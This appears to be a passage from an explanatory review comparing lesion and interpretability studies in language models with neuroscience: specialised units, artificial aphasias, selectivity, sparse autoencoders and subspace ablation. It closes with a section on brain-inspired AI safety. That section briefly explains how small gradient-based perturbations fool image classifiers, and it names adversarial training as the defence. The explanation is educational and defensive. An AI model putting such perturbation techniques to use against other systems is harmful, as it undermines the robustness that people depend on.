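Tasks from the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. If each set had 1,000 units, these overlaps would mean about 229 and 58 shared units. Two sets of 1,000 drawn at random from a million units would share about one. Even tasks from different domains therefore share far more units than expected by chance, so the domains are only relatively separate.

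Han and colleagues tested whether the units mattered by lesioning the top units for one task while the model did another. They lesioned the units by replacing their values with those from the alternative version of the second task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't. The drop varied a lot between domains.

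| Domain of the lesioned units | Tasks | Drop on the domain's other tasks | Drop on other domains' tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning has so many tasks that it supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain comparisons and raises the average. If each domain counted equally, the average drop would be about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between the two kinds of drop was not statistically significant. The evidence is strongest for language and formal reasoning, where lesions in either domain greatly impaired that domain's tasks and had little effect on any others. This double dissociation is much clearer than the one in the made-up example with p and q.

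However, the divisions become less distinct as the lesions grow. When Han and colleagues used the top 0.05% of units, the sets for tasks from the same domain overlapped 5.4 times as much as those for tasks from different domains. With the top 5%, the ratio was 1.4. They point out that larger sets overlap more for purely mathematical reasons, but two random 5% sets would overlap by only about 2.6%, whereas the sets for tasks from different domains overlapped by 10.2%. Lesions of this size in one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B, lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points across domains. This looks like a small core of specialised units and many more that serve several domains to different degrees, which is closer to Plaut and Shallice's networks than to a set of separate modules.

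The size of the effect also depended heavily on the kind of lesion. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacement lesions of the formal reasoning units lowered performance on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, mean lesions by 8.0 and zero lesions by 6.2. For physical reasoning, the drops were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points. Replacement lesions are designed to avoid unnatural activations, so those can't be the main explanation for the large drops. But the headline figure of 25.9 points measures how much wrong information in these units can hurt performance. Performance falls much less when the information is only removed, perhaps because other units carry it too. With all three methods, the drops were still larger within domains than across them.

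Shared vocabulary might explain some of the overlap, since physical tasks mention objects and social tasks mention people. Han and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It got both versions of a problem right 77% of the time for language but at most 9% in the other three domains. Guessing would give 25%, but GPT-2 scored lower because it mostly chose the same answer for both versions. Its units showed a weak division between domains, which nearly disappeared when the researchers left out the language tasks. They conclude that the divisions appear only in models that can do the tasks.

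That conclusion may be right, but attribution patching is a way to find units that change the answer between two versions of a problem. If the answer hardly changes, the attributions may be mostly noise, and we would see little overlap however GPT-2 was organised. A more convincing control compared the text of the prompts directly. Grouping the tasks by prompt similarity recovered the four domains with a score of 0.39 at best, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while grouping them by shared units scored 0.78. Shared formats could still contribute, because seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples.

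Han and colleagues suspect that brains and language models specialise because separate units keep tasks from interfering with one another, both when a system has to do several at once and when learning one would otherwise disturb another. Their experiments don't test this. Another theory is that specialisation saves energy, because fewer neurons have to be active at a time. But language models specialise even though their training doesn't penalise them for using many units, so saving energy can't be necessary for specialisation. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has measured brain responses to many of the 46 tasks, so part of the match with the brain rests on their judgement about which network each task would use.

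Even if these units do what Han and colleagues think, changing other parts of the network might also change the behaviour. The Transmitter reports that researchers can alter a network's output in specific ways by modifying weights outside the part that a localisation method has identified. This can happen because many layers add to the residual stream, and the score for "are" over "is" depends on the sum of their contributions. If the units that track number contribute 1.2, subtracting 1.2 in a different layer would change the score by the same amount as removing their contribution. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the edited part normally produces the behaviour.

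### Artificial aphasias

Several groups have applied Hinton and Shallice's approach to modern language models and compared the damaged models with people who have aphasia. Their studies often refer to two classic types of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and in broken grammar but understand relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

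Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, lesioned two related models, an ordinary transformer and a mixture-of-experts model. In the second, each layer has 64 small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to eight of them. They further trained copies of both models on transcripts of people with either Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and noted which parts contributed most to the learning. They then damaged up to 2% of those parts in the original models. Given the prompt "How are you today?", the mixture-of-experts model with a Broca lesion produced only "Yes", and the ordinary model with a Wernicke lesion produced "You are not an AI model."

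They also gave the models a text version of a clinical test that is scored out of 100. Targeted lesions lowered the score more than random lesions of the same size. But the test defines aphasia as a score below 93.8, and the undamaged models scored only about 94 to 95, so almost any damage would count as aphasia. The total score also measures a problem's severity, not its type. In the ordinary transformer, Broca and Wernicke lesions produced similarly low scores. The scores differed more in the mixture-of-experts model, where Wernicke lesions did more harm. In their 2025 study, Wang and colleagues had also frozen the damaged experts and retrained the intact ones on everyday conversations, which restored a good deal of the model's language ability.

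Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, tried to match individual patients. They used results from 278 people with aphasia on a 175-picture test that sorts answers into seven categories. Someone who sees a picture of a cat might say "dog" (a semantic error), "mat" (a formal error, a real word that sounds similar), an invented word or nothing at all. The researchers added noise to the weights of one layer at a time in LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes pictures as well as text. They tested 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units affected and amount of noise, each with 50 random seeds.

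For 97.8% of the patients, at least one of these 200,000 runs matched the patient's results in six or more of the seven categories. With so many attempts, some matches are bound to be luck. Yang and colleagues estimated how many by drawing only five settings at a time. Real settings matched 34.9% of patients, while made-up ones, which combined the counts for each category at random, matched 25.8%. If every patient were equally easy to match, a hundred made-up settings would match over 99% of them. The 97.8% is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the difference between 34.9% and 25.8% is better evidence that the model's errors occur together in a human-like way.

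The model's match to patients didn't seem to depend much on which units in a layer received the noise. In a control experiment, Yang and colleagues damaged only the units most involved in naming pictures, and the model matched patients about equally well. The model also made too few formal errors. Damage to the most susceptible layer produced them in at most about 8% of answers, compared with an average of 38% in patients who mainly make this kind of error.

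A model could copy a patient's mix of errors while failing on completely different pictures. In their follow-up, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether the same pictures cause trouble for both. Because LLaVA has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word, they predicted that it would match patients on errors of meaning but not on formal errors or on invented words that sound nothing like the target. Using 88 patients and about 37 million naming attempts, they found correlations across pictures of 0.32 to 0.50 for six of the study's eight categories. The two categories they had expected to fail had correlations of 0.11 and 0.08, neither significant.

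This is the most persuasive of the human-like results, because the model failed where its design gave a reason to expect failure. The prediction about formal errors wasn't entirely new, since the earlier study had already found that the model makes too few of them. But having too few errors to correlate doesn't seem to fully explain the failure, because patients make far fewer mixed errors (related to the target in both sound and meaning) than formal ones, and the mixed errors did match. The correlations might also arise because some pictures show unusual objects or are hard to make out, which could lead both patients and damaged models to make errors on them.

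Roll and colleagues came to a different conclusion. They made 2,528 lesions in five language models of about a billion parameters each. For each lesion, they set between a quarter and all of the weights in one component to zero. An AI model scored the resulting 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia, along with 6,000 transcripts of human speech, five-sixths of them from people with aphasia. All the symptoms appeared in the models, but at very different rates.

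| Symptom | Human transcripts | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off-topic answers | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently. In a smaller set that speech therapists had labelled, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, compared with three in the models. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a classic syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did.

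Some details of the method probably exaggerate the contrast. The models always output the most likely next token, which makes loops more likely, and the scores for individual symptoms depend on which AI model does the scoring. Zeroing weights may also put a network into states it never encountered in training. Roll and colleagues therefore treat a lesion as a stress test rather than a guide to what the component normally does. They got very similar results when they replaced the weights with their average rather than zero, so zeroing doesn't seem to explain the difference from people.

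The effects also depended on which part of the model was lesioned. Damage to the feed-forward parts led to somewhat more vague, short or off-topic answers, and damage to attention led to more problems with sounds and fluency. Lesions in the last 30% of a model's layers had almost no effect. Middle and late layers often give the best predictions of brain recordings, so a layer can contain information that helps predict brain activity even when damaging it hardly affects the model's answers.

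The studies by Wang, Yang and Roll conflict less than their titles suggest. Wang's and Yang's groups selected lesions to test whether a model could be made to resemble a patient, whereas Roll and colleagues asked what lesions usually do. Roll's group also found some resemblance when they searched for it. The usual result is probably more useful for learning about aphasia from lesioned models, because a stroke damages whatever tissue loses its blood supply, and people still develop recognisable syndromes even though nobody selected the location.

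*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) examined whether Broca-type and Wernicke-type lesions involve different parts of a model. It searched for sets of attention heads whose removal made a model tell the story of Cinderella, or explain how to make a sandwich, like someone with a particular type of aphasia. A classifier trained on patients' speech evaluated the results and rejected text that was merely scrambled. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 cases across 11 models. In one case, removing 101 heads reduced a fluent Cinderella story to a broken fragment, although the model still confirmed that it knew the story.

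The Broca and Wernicke lesions for the same model and task typically shared 54% of the smaller lesion's heads, about three times the overlap expected by chance. When removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made it more Wernicke-like too. On other prompts, the lesioned models' language was clearly worse in general, but only one of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. The search seems to have found ways to make one particular answer look like Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, rather than separate parts of the model responsible for grammar and meaning.

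When a search such as Yang's finds a lesion that matches a patient on one test, the next step is to check whether it predicts the same patient's results on another. Until then, the match may be specific to the first test, like the lesions that produced Broca's aphasia only when the model generated text about Cinderella.

### Lesions that only work in combination

Most of these experiments damage one unit, head or layer at a time, or start from a ranking of individual parts, which makes it easy to miss parts that can replace each other. In the example of two units that each send 1 to a unit with a maximum output of 1, removing either has no effect, so both look useless. Roll and colleagues similarly found that damaging a single layer of a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, produced no detectable symptoms, but symptoms returned when they damaged several layers at once.

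Other lesions have their effect only when nearly all of their parts are removed. In the October study, for most heads in a typical lesion, restoring that head alone ended the aphasia-like answer. But the model rarely recovered. About 80% of the new answers were scrambled text, and only 13% resembled normal speech. A head's effect therefore depends on which other heads are missing, and cannot be predicted from what each head does by itself.

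A complete test would lesion every combination of units. If each unit is either removed or left intact, a network with n units has 2ⁿ − 1 possible lesions. Twenty units allow just over a million. For the 1,311 units in the smallest of Han and colleagues' sets, the number has 395 digits. Some methods can skip most combinations in easy cases, but The Transmitter describes theoretical results showing that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The problem remains even if an approximate understanding is enough.

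These are worst cases, and trained networks may be more orderly. The language units in Han and colleagues' experiments, for example, were fairly easy to find and had consistent effects across six models. But testing only a tiny fraction of the combinations of units can show that one set matters for a task without ruling out that another set could do the same job.

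## Single units, selectivity and directions in activation space

Researchers cannot lesion every combination of units, so they need a way to choose which to try first. Neuroscientists have usually started with what a cell responds to, and many people who study artificial networks have done the same. To find out how a network recognises bedrooms, for example, they might start with a unit that is active for pictures of beds and little else. But selectivity has turned out to be an unreliable guide to what a unit contributes, and much recent work looks instead for directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of many units.

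### Tuning curves and the selectivity index

A tuning curve gives a cell's average response for each value of a stimulus property. A cell that fires 2 spikes for a horizontal edge, 20 for an edge at 60 degrees and 3 for a vertical one is tuned to about 60 degrees. In a network that classifies images, the closest equivalent is a unit's mean activation for each class.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed an index from neuroscience that reduces such a curve to one number:

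selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes. If activations can't be negative, the index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to everything, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one class. A unit that averages 6 for bedrooms and 2 for other scenes has a selectivity of 4/8, or 0.5.

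Some informative units have low selectivity scores. Suppose a unit's means for four classes are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Its selectivity is (4 − 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.33, although its activation could separate all four classes if it varied little among pictures of the same class. The index also doesn't measure what a cell responds to least. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes neurons whose activity depends on both a preferred feature and an "anti-preferred" one, so their weakest responses carry information too. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the rest of the system uses the unit, as the microprocessor's brightness-tuned transistors illustrate.

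### Cells and units that respond to one person

The most famous selective cells were recorded in people with epilepsy. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight patients whose surgeons had placed electrodes deep in the brain to find where their seizures began. The researchers showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, they showed several different pictures of whatever had made a cell respond.

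One cell in a patient's hippocampus responded to all seven photographs showing the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It fired about five spikes per picture and was almost silent for nearly everything else, including photographs of her with Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. A third recording, which mixed several cells, responded to the Sydney Opera House and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. This suggests that the response depended on what the patient thought the building was.

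The researchers recorded 993 signals, 343 from single cells and the rest from small groups of cells. Of the 993, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing. Only eight also responded to a person's name. A newer study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, found 314 neurons that each responded to exactly one picture. Of these, 86 also responded to the matching written name, and the study calls them "concept cells".

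Quian Quiroga and colleagues reject the idea that the brain has one cell for each person we know. Eight of their 51 signals responded to two different people or things. They also point out that they would have been unlikely to find so many matches in half an hour if each cell responded to only one person or thing. If a patient knew 10,000 people and things and each cell responded to just one of them, a set of 94 pictures would include the right one for a given cell about 0.9% of the time. With some 47 signals per session, we would expect a match in fewer than half of the sessions, but the researchers found about six per session. They had chosen some pictures to suit the patient, and many signals mixed several cells, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

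*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes similar units in CLIP, OpenAI's network trained on pictures with captions. One unit responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, spiders and the written word "spider". A face unit in an older vision network, by contrast, responded to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of them. CLIP has no unit specifically for Jennifer Aniston, but its unit for the television series *Friends* responds to her.

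OpenAI's account of the work also reports units for other famous people, emotions and regions of the world. One "finance" unit responds to piggy banks and to the text "$$$". The researchers activated it by adding text to a picture of a dog, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. At least some of these units therefore probably affect CLIP's answers, although the added text would change many other units too.

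However, the researchers couldn't find a unit for San Francisco, even though CLIP could often identify photographs taken there. The information didn't seem to divide neatly into units for things like "California" and "city". They suspected that it lay along a direction in activation space or in some more complicated arrangement, which a search for selective units alone would have missed.

### Removing selective units

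Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more than others. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs and a 50-layer one for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network did on new pictures.

Selectivity barely predicted the damage. In the digit network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095. In the 11-layer network it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less harm, though nearly all of this negative relationship came from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than the rest. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or generating images that maximize a unit's activation, may mislead researchers about how a network works. (Zero lesions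 did less damage here than mean lesions, perhaps because units of this type are often at zero anyway.)

They also found that networks which had memorised their training examples depended more on individual units. When they trained networks on shuffled labels, which can only be memorised, accuracy fell faster as they removed units. Among 200 networks with the same design and correct labels, the five that did best on new pictures also lost less accuracy when units were removed than the five that did worst.

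A few months later, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argued that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They studied a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. A 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so it is easy to miss if only the average is measured.

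For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing the ten units that mattered most for a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

With 365 classes, the damage to the worst-affected class will always look fairly large, so Zhou and colleagues compared removing a unit with removing a random direction in activation space. To remove a direction, they rotated the space at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. This harmed the worst-affected class less than removing a real unit did. They also used the selectivity of units in some networks to learn to predict which class depended most on a given unit in another network. The predictions were right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3%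 for random guessing.

These results don't contradict those of Morcos and colleagues, since removing selective units from the places network also did little damage to overall accuracy. A selective unit can be important for only a few classes. The bed unit, for example, is a good place to start when investigating why a network fails on bedrooms.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

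A lesion shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit it has come to rely on. It can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore added the selectivity index to the loss during training:

new loss = ordinary loss − α × mean selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The table gives some results for ResNet18, a convolutional network, on a task with small photographs.

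| Setting of α | Mean selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no clear difference from ordinary training |

Accuracy began to fall when selectivity dropped below about 0.1. A second network, on an easier task, could lose about 95% of its selectivity with only a 2-point drop in accuracy. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at α = 5 the accuracy of ResNet18 fell to about 25%.

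The penalty could simply move selectivity from single units to combinations of units, where the index wouldn't detect it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the linear combinations of units with the highest selectivity. Selectivity had fallen in these combinations too, so it hadn't simply moved. But they were still more selective than single units, and in the last two convolutional layers the penalty hardly affected them. This makes sense because the network's final output has to distinguish the classes.

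These networks therefore do not need most of the class selectivity they normally learn. The experiment is less informative about units like the bed detector, because Leavitt and Morcos controlled only selectivity for whole classes, and a bed is a feature that several classes share. They also tested only image classifiers. Still, a selective unit may be one of many possible solutions, even when it matters in the network that has it.

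### Mixed selectivity in the cortex

Neuroscientists had similar doubts about single-cell tuning. Many cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, respond to combinations of things, such as what an animal sees and which rule it is following. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, the term for this, "mixed selectivity", comes from work on this region by Mattia Rigotti and colleagues.

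The mixing can be linear or nonlinear. In linear mixing, the response is a weighted sum of the separate effects. In nonlinear mixing, the effect of one thing depends on another, and this can make a task much easier. Suppose that c is 1 if a light is red and 0 if it is green, and that r is 1 if the rule is "reverse" and 0 if it is "normal". The animal should press a lever when exactly one of the two is 1. No weighted sum of c and r, followed by a threshold, gives the right answer in all four cases. But if one neuron responds to the product cr, a later neuron can simply calculate

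c + r − 2cr

which is 1 when the animal should press and 0 when it shouldn't.

Rigotti's group found this advantage in recordings from monkeys doing a memory task. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that nonlinear mixing raises the dimensionality of the population's activity, meaning the number of coordinates needed to describe it. The number of distinctions a linear readout can make grows exponentially with dimensionality, so a flexible brain region might do better with cells that are hard to label.

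It is less clear how common such cells are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in the two regions it compares. A cell with mixed selectivity can also be highly selective. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* treats the Jennifer Aniston cell as an example, because the cell responds to a conjunction of features (female, actress, blonde) and not to each of them separately.

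### More features than units

Artificial networks may mix features for a different reason, which is to fit more of them into a limited number of neurons. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes superposition as what happens when a system linearly represents more concepts than it has neurons, and applies the idea to both brains and AI.

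Two units, for example, can represent three features if each feature has its own direction and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a function that turns negative numbers into zero leaves only the first. If the first two features are present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, they cancel out, and the activations are the same as if none were. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once. It also makes both units help represent several features, so neither has a simple tuning curve.

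A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover such directions. It turns a layer's activations, a, into a much longer list of numbers, z, and then uses z to rebuild a. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the standard objective, which in slightly simpler notation is

‖a − rebuilt a‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises large values in z, so most entries are at or near zero for any given input. Each entry in z has a direction in activation space. To work out what an entry represents, researchers look at which inputs make it large. The entries often correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or a grammatical pattern.

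Neuroscientists first used sparse coding to explain why visual neurons respond as they do. The data were photographs, and the neurons were the sparse features. In language models, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) points out, the units are the data and the features are what researchers hope to find. The paper also mentions several projects that study the method's limits, such as whether an autoencoder misses features that researchers expect it to find.

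### Sparse autoencoders and brain recordings

Neuroscientists have begun to use sparse autoencoders on their own data. Costa, Matias and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders for mechanistic insights on neural computation in naturalistic experiments*, studied recordings of dopamine-releasing fibres in mice behaving fairly naturally. *NLDisco* is a tutorial and software pipeline that applies sparse autoencoders to large neural recordings and looks for features that match the animal's behaviour or surroundings. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) puts an autoencoder inside a transformer trained on recordings from the mouse visual cortex, so its features describe the transformer and would still need to be checked against the brain.

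Others use features from language models to interpret encoding models, as Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) do in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*. An ordinary encoding model assigns weights to thousands of units that nobody can label, but if each input to the regression has a meaning, the weights might show what a brain region responds to.

*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) divides each layer of GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B into 16,000 to 32,000 features and sorts them by type. Features related to meaning reached 94% of the best score for predicting brain activity, well above control sets of features with the same variance. This indicates which part of the model's activations the regression needs, but the score itself was a correlation of only 0.285. In other datasets, simple word vectors have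 accounted for much of what language models predict, so "meaning" here could be mostly the meanings of individual words.

### Removing a direction instead of a unit

If functions lie along directions, lesioning single units can make a well-organised system look hopelessly tangled. Suppose a system has two neurons and two functions. One function needs the number x, the other needs y, and the neurons carry

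n₁ = x + y

n₂ = x − y

Later stages can recover both numbers, since x = (n₁ + n₂)/2 and y = (n₁ − n₂)/2. The table shows what they recover after different lesions when x is 3 and y is 1.

| Lesion | n₁ | n₂ | Recovered x | Recovered y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Remove neuron 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Remove neuron 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove direction x | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove direction y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

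Removing either neuron harms both functions, so an experimenter might conclude that the system has no separate parts. Removing direction x, which means subtracting x from both neurons, destroys one function and leaves the other intact. Removing direction y does the reverse, so the two removals form a perfect double dissociation.

Here the two directions are at right angles, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them. But if n₁ = x + y and n₂ = y, no rotation gives one coordinate that depends only on x and another that depends only on y. A general linear map can also stretch and skew the space, so it can recover x and y as x = n₁ − n₂ and y = n₂.

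Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such hidden divisions in trained networks. They began with recurrent networks of 256 units, each trained on 11 tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to animals. In one task, the network has to point in the opposite direction to a stimulus. In another, it has to report which of two stimuli is stronger. The researchers trained a map that put the information for each task into its own subspace, then set one subspace at a time to zero while the network worked. They scored the result as

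score = smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop

with negative scores counted as zero. If one lesion cost its own task 60 points of accuracy and the other task 10, and the second lesion cost its own task 50 and the other 5, the score would be 0.50 − 0.10, or 0.40.

The result depended on the units' nonlinear function. Softplus is a smoothed version of the function that sets negative sums to zero, while tanh maps every sum to a value between −1 and 1.

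| What the lesion removes | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by their activity in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Like earlier researchers, Saha and colleagues found no clear groups of specialised units in tanh networks. Even the best division of the units that their search found scored only 0.08. But the two tasks do depend on partly separate subspaces, which a unit-by-unit lesion study would have missed.

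A flexible enough map could create a division that isn't there. Saha and colleagues tested for this in a second kind of network, which receives information about motion and colour and must report one or the other. Maps trained on the real task averaged 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. In the first set of networks, pairs of tasks that share most of their computation never scored above about 0.05. The divisions therefore seem to be real, though far from complete.

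In the motion and colour networks, a standard neuroscience method found the single direction that best tracked each quantity. These directions accounted for about 77% of the variation in motion and 76% in colour, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The linear map, using 15 dimensions for each task, lowered accuracy by about 39 points on motion and less than 4 on colour. So a direction, like a selective unit, can track a quantity closely even if the network doesn't rely on it.

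Saha and colleagues also separated content from artistic style in vision models, and grammar from meaning in language models, but the evidence here is weaker. The abstract describes these as results of subspace ablation, although the main experiments checked which pictures or sentences were near one another in each subspace. In the vision model Swin-Base, a picture's neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share its style as its neighbours in the content subspace were. With a simple division of the units, the ratio was 1.1. This shows that the information is separable, but only lesions could show that the model uses it separately. The researchers name behavioural tests as the next step.

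The style subspace better predicted fMRI responses in early visual areas, while the content subspace better predicted those in higher visual areas. In the brain's language areas, the meaning subspace predicted responses better than the grammar subspace, but the original, unseparated activations predicted them best.

### Separate units in large language models

These results need not conflict with the lesion experiments of Han, Andreas and colleagues, who found that small sets of units in large language models mattered much more for some domains than for others. Separate sets of units are the simplest case of separate subspaces, in which the directions line up with the units, so a network can have both.

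The two groups also studied different functions. Language and formal reasoning are very different, and a model may often need one without the other, whereas nearly every sentence has both grammar and meaning. Researchers have also found no reliable separation between grammar and meaning within the human brain's language areas.

Where the units are in the model probably matters as well. Han and colleagues studied units inside the feed-forward parts, where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. Saha and colleagues used the outputs of whole layers. In the residual stream, someone could rotate all the vectors and adjust the weights around them to compensate, and the model would give nearly the same answers. So there is little reason for a feature to line up with a single coordinate there. Inside the feed-forward parts, a rotation would change the results, which gives units more reason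 to specialise. (This can't be the whole explanation, since tanh also acts on each unit separately and didn't produce specialised units.)

Nobody seems to have run both analyses on the same activations. If a learned rotation of Han's feed-forward units separated the functions much more cleanly than the units themselves, the specialised units would appear to be only the most easily detected part of a larger subspace. If the rotation made little difference, the units would already be a good description. Han and colleagues found overlap in larger sets of units, which makes the first outcome somewhat more likely.

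### When the data change

A subspace found by analysing activations on one set of inputs may describe the network poorly on others. An explanation that looks right on the original data but fails elsewhere is often called an interpretability illusion.

Reducing many units to the few directions that vary most can produce such an illusion. Suppose a network's output is x + 5w, and w stays between −0.01 and 0.01 on all the texts a researcher analyses. An account based only on x will be wrong by at most 0.05 on those texts, so it will look excellent. But if w is 1 on a new kind of text, the same account will be wrong by 5. The output always depended strongly on the w direction, but the original texts barely activated it.

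Features that always occur together cause a different problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a method that only reconstructs activations cannot reliably separate two such features without further assumptions. For example, if every bed in a set of photographs has a pillow on it, and the network represents beds along (1, 0) and pillows along (0, 1), then every photograph of a bed has the activations (1, 1). An autoencoder would find a single direction, which a researcher might reasonably label "bed". Removing that direction would completely remove the bed from the activations for all of these photographs. But a photograph of a bare bed has the activations (1, 0), and removing the same direction leaves (0.5, −0.5), which is half of the bed and a negative amount of pillow that the network may never have encountered.

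The subspaces found by Saha and colleagues generalized to some new data. The researchers trained the vision maps on photographs redrawn in the styles of paintings, then tested them on pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The content subspace grouped these pictures by shape and the style subspace grouped them by texture, although both subspaces did well on texture, perhaps because the categories were broad. The language maps trained on one collection of sentences also worked on another.

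Those tests cover only a small part of the inputs a network might encounter, and a researcher who lesions a subspace can't check them all. It makes sense to look first for inputs that separate things that usually occur together, such as a bed without a pillow, and to repeat the lesion with those.

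## Whether brain data can make AI systems safer

A network that does well on familiar inputs may fail on new ones, which is a safety problem. People usually cope better with the unfamiliar, so some neuroscientists hope to make AI systems safer by making them more like brains. So far, their experiments have mostly covered image recognition and language processing. One group tried to improve models' moral judgements using brain scans but failed. None of the experiments tested whether brain data change a system's goals or make it more honest.

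### The case for copying the brain

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case that brain data can make AI safer. People are the only known agents with general intelligence. They handle new kinds of situations, explore the world fairly safely, understand what others mean and cooperate. These abilities come from how the brain is built and how it learns, so understanding them might let researchers build them into AI.

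The roadmap uses a framework from DeepMind that divides technical safety into robustness (coping with unexpected or hostile inputs), specification (getting a system to do what people mean) and assurance (checking that it does). Copying the brain's sensory systems would mainly help with robustness. Fine-tuning (further training) on brain recordings might also help with specification, because the recordings reflect how people reach a decision as well as what they decide. A detailed simulation of a human brain might have human values from the start.

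Mineault and colleagues raise an obvious objection, which is that people aren't reliably safe. They note that people fight wars, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate, and that a faithful copy of the brain would copy all of this. They therefore want to copy only the robustness of perception and the capacity to cooperate and understand other minds. This seems workable for perception, because a simple test shows whether the network has become more robust. It is harder for social abilities, because understanding other minds well can help someone deceive as well as cooperate.

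### Robustness to altered pictures

Networks that classify pictures are easy to fool. An attacker who can calculate the network's gradients can find a change, δ, that is too small for a person to notice but makes the network's answer wrong:

altered picture = x + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Tiny changes to a picture can fool a network because their effects add up. If a unit has 10,000 inputs with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, raising each input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering each of the others by 0.01 increases the unit's sum by 1. The best defence so far is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered pictures as well as normal ones.

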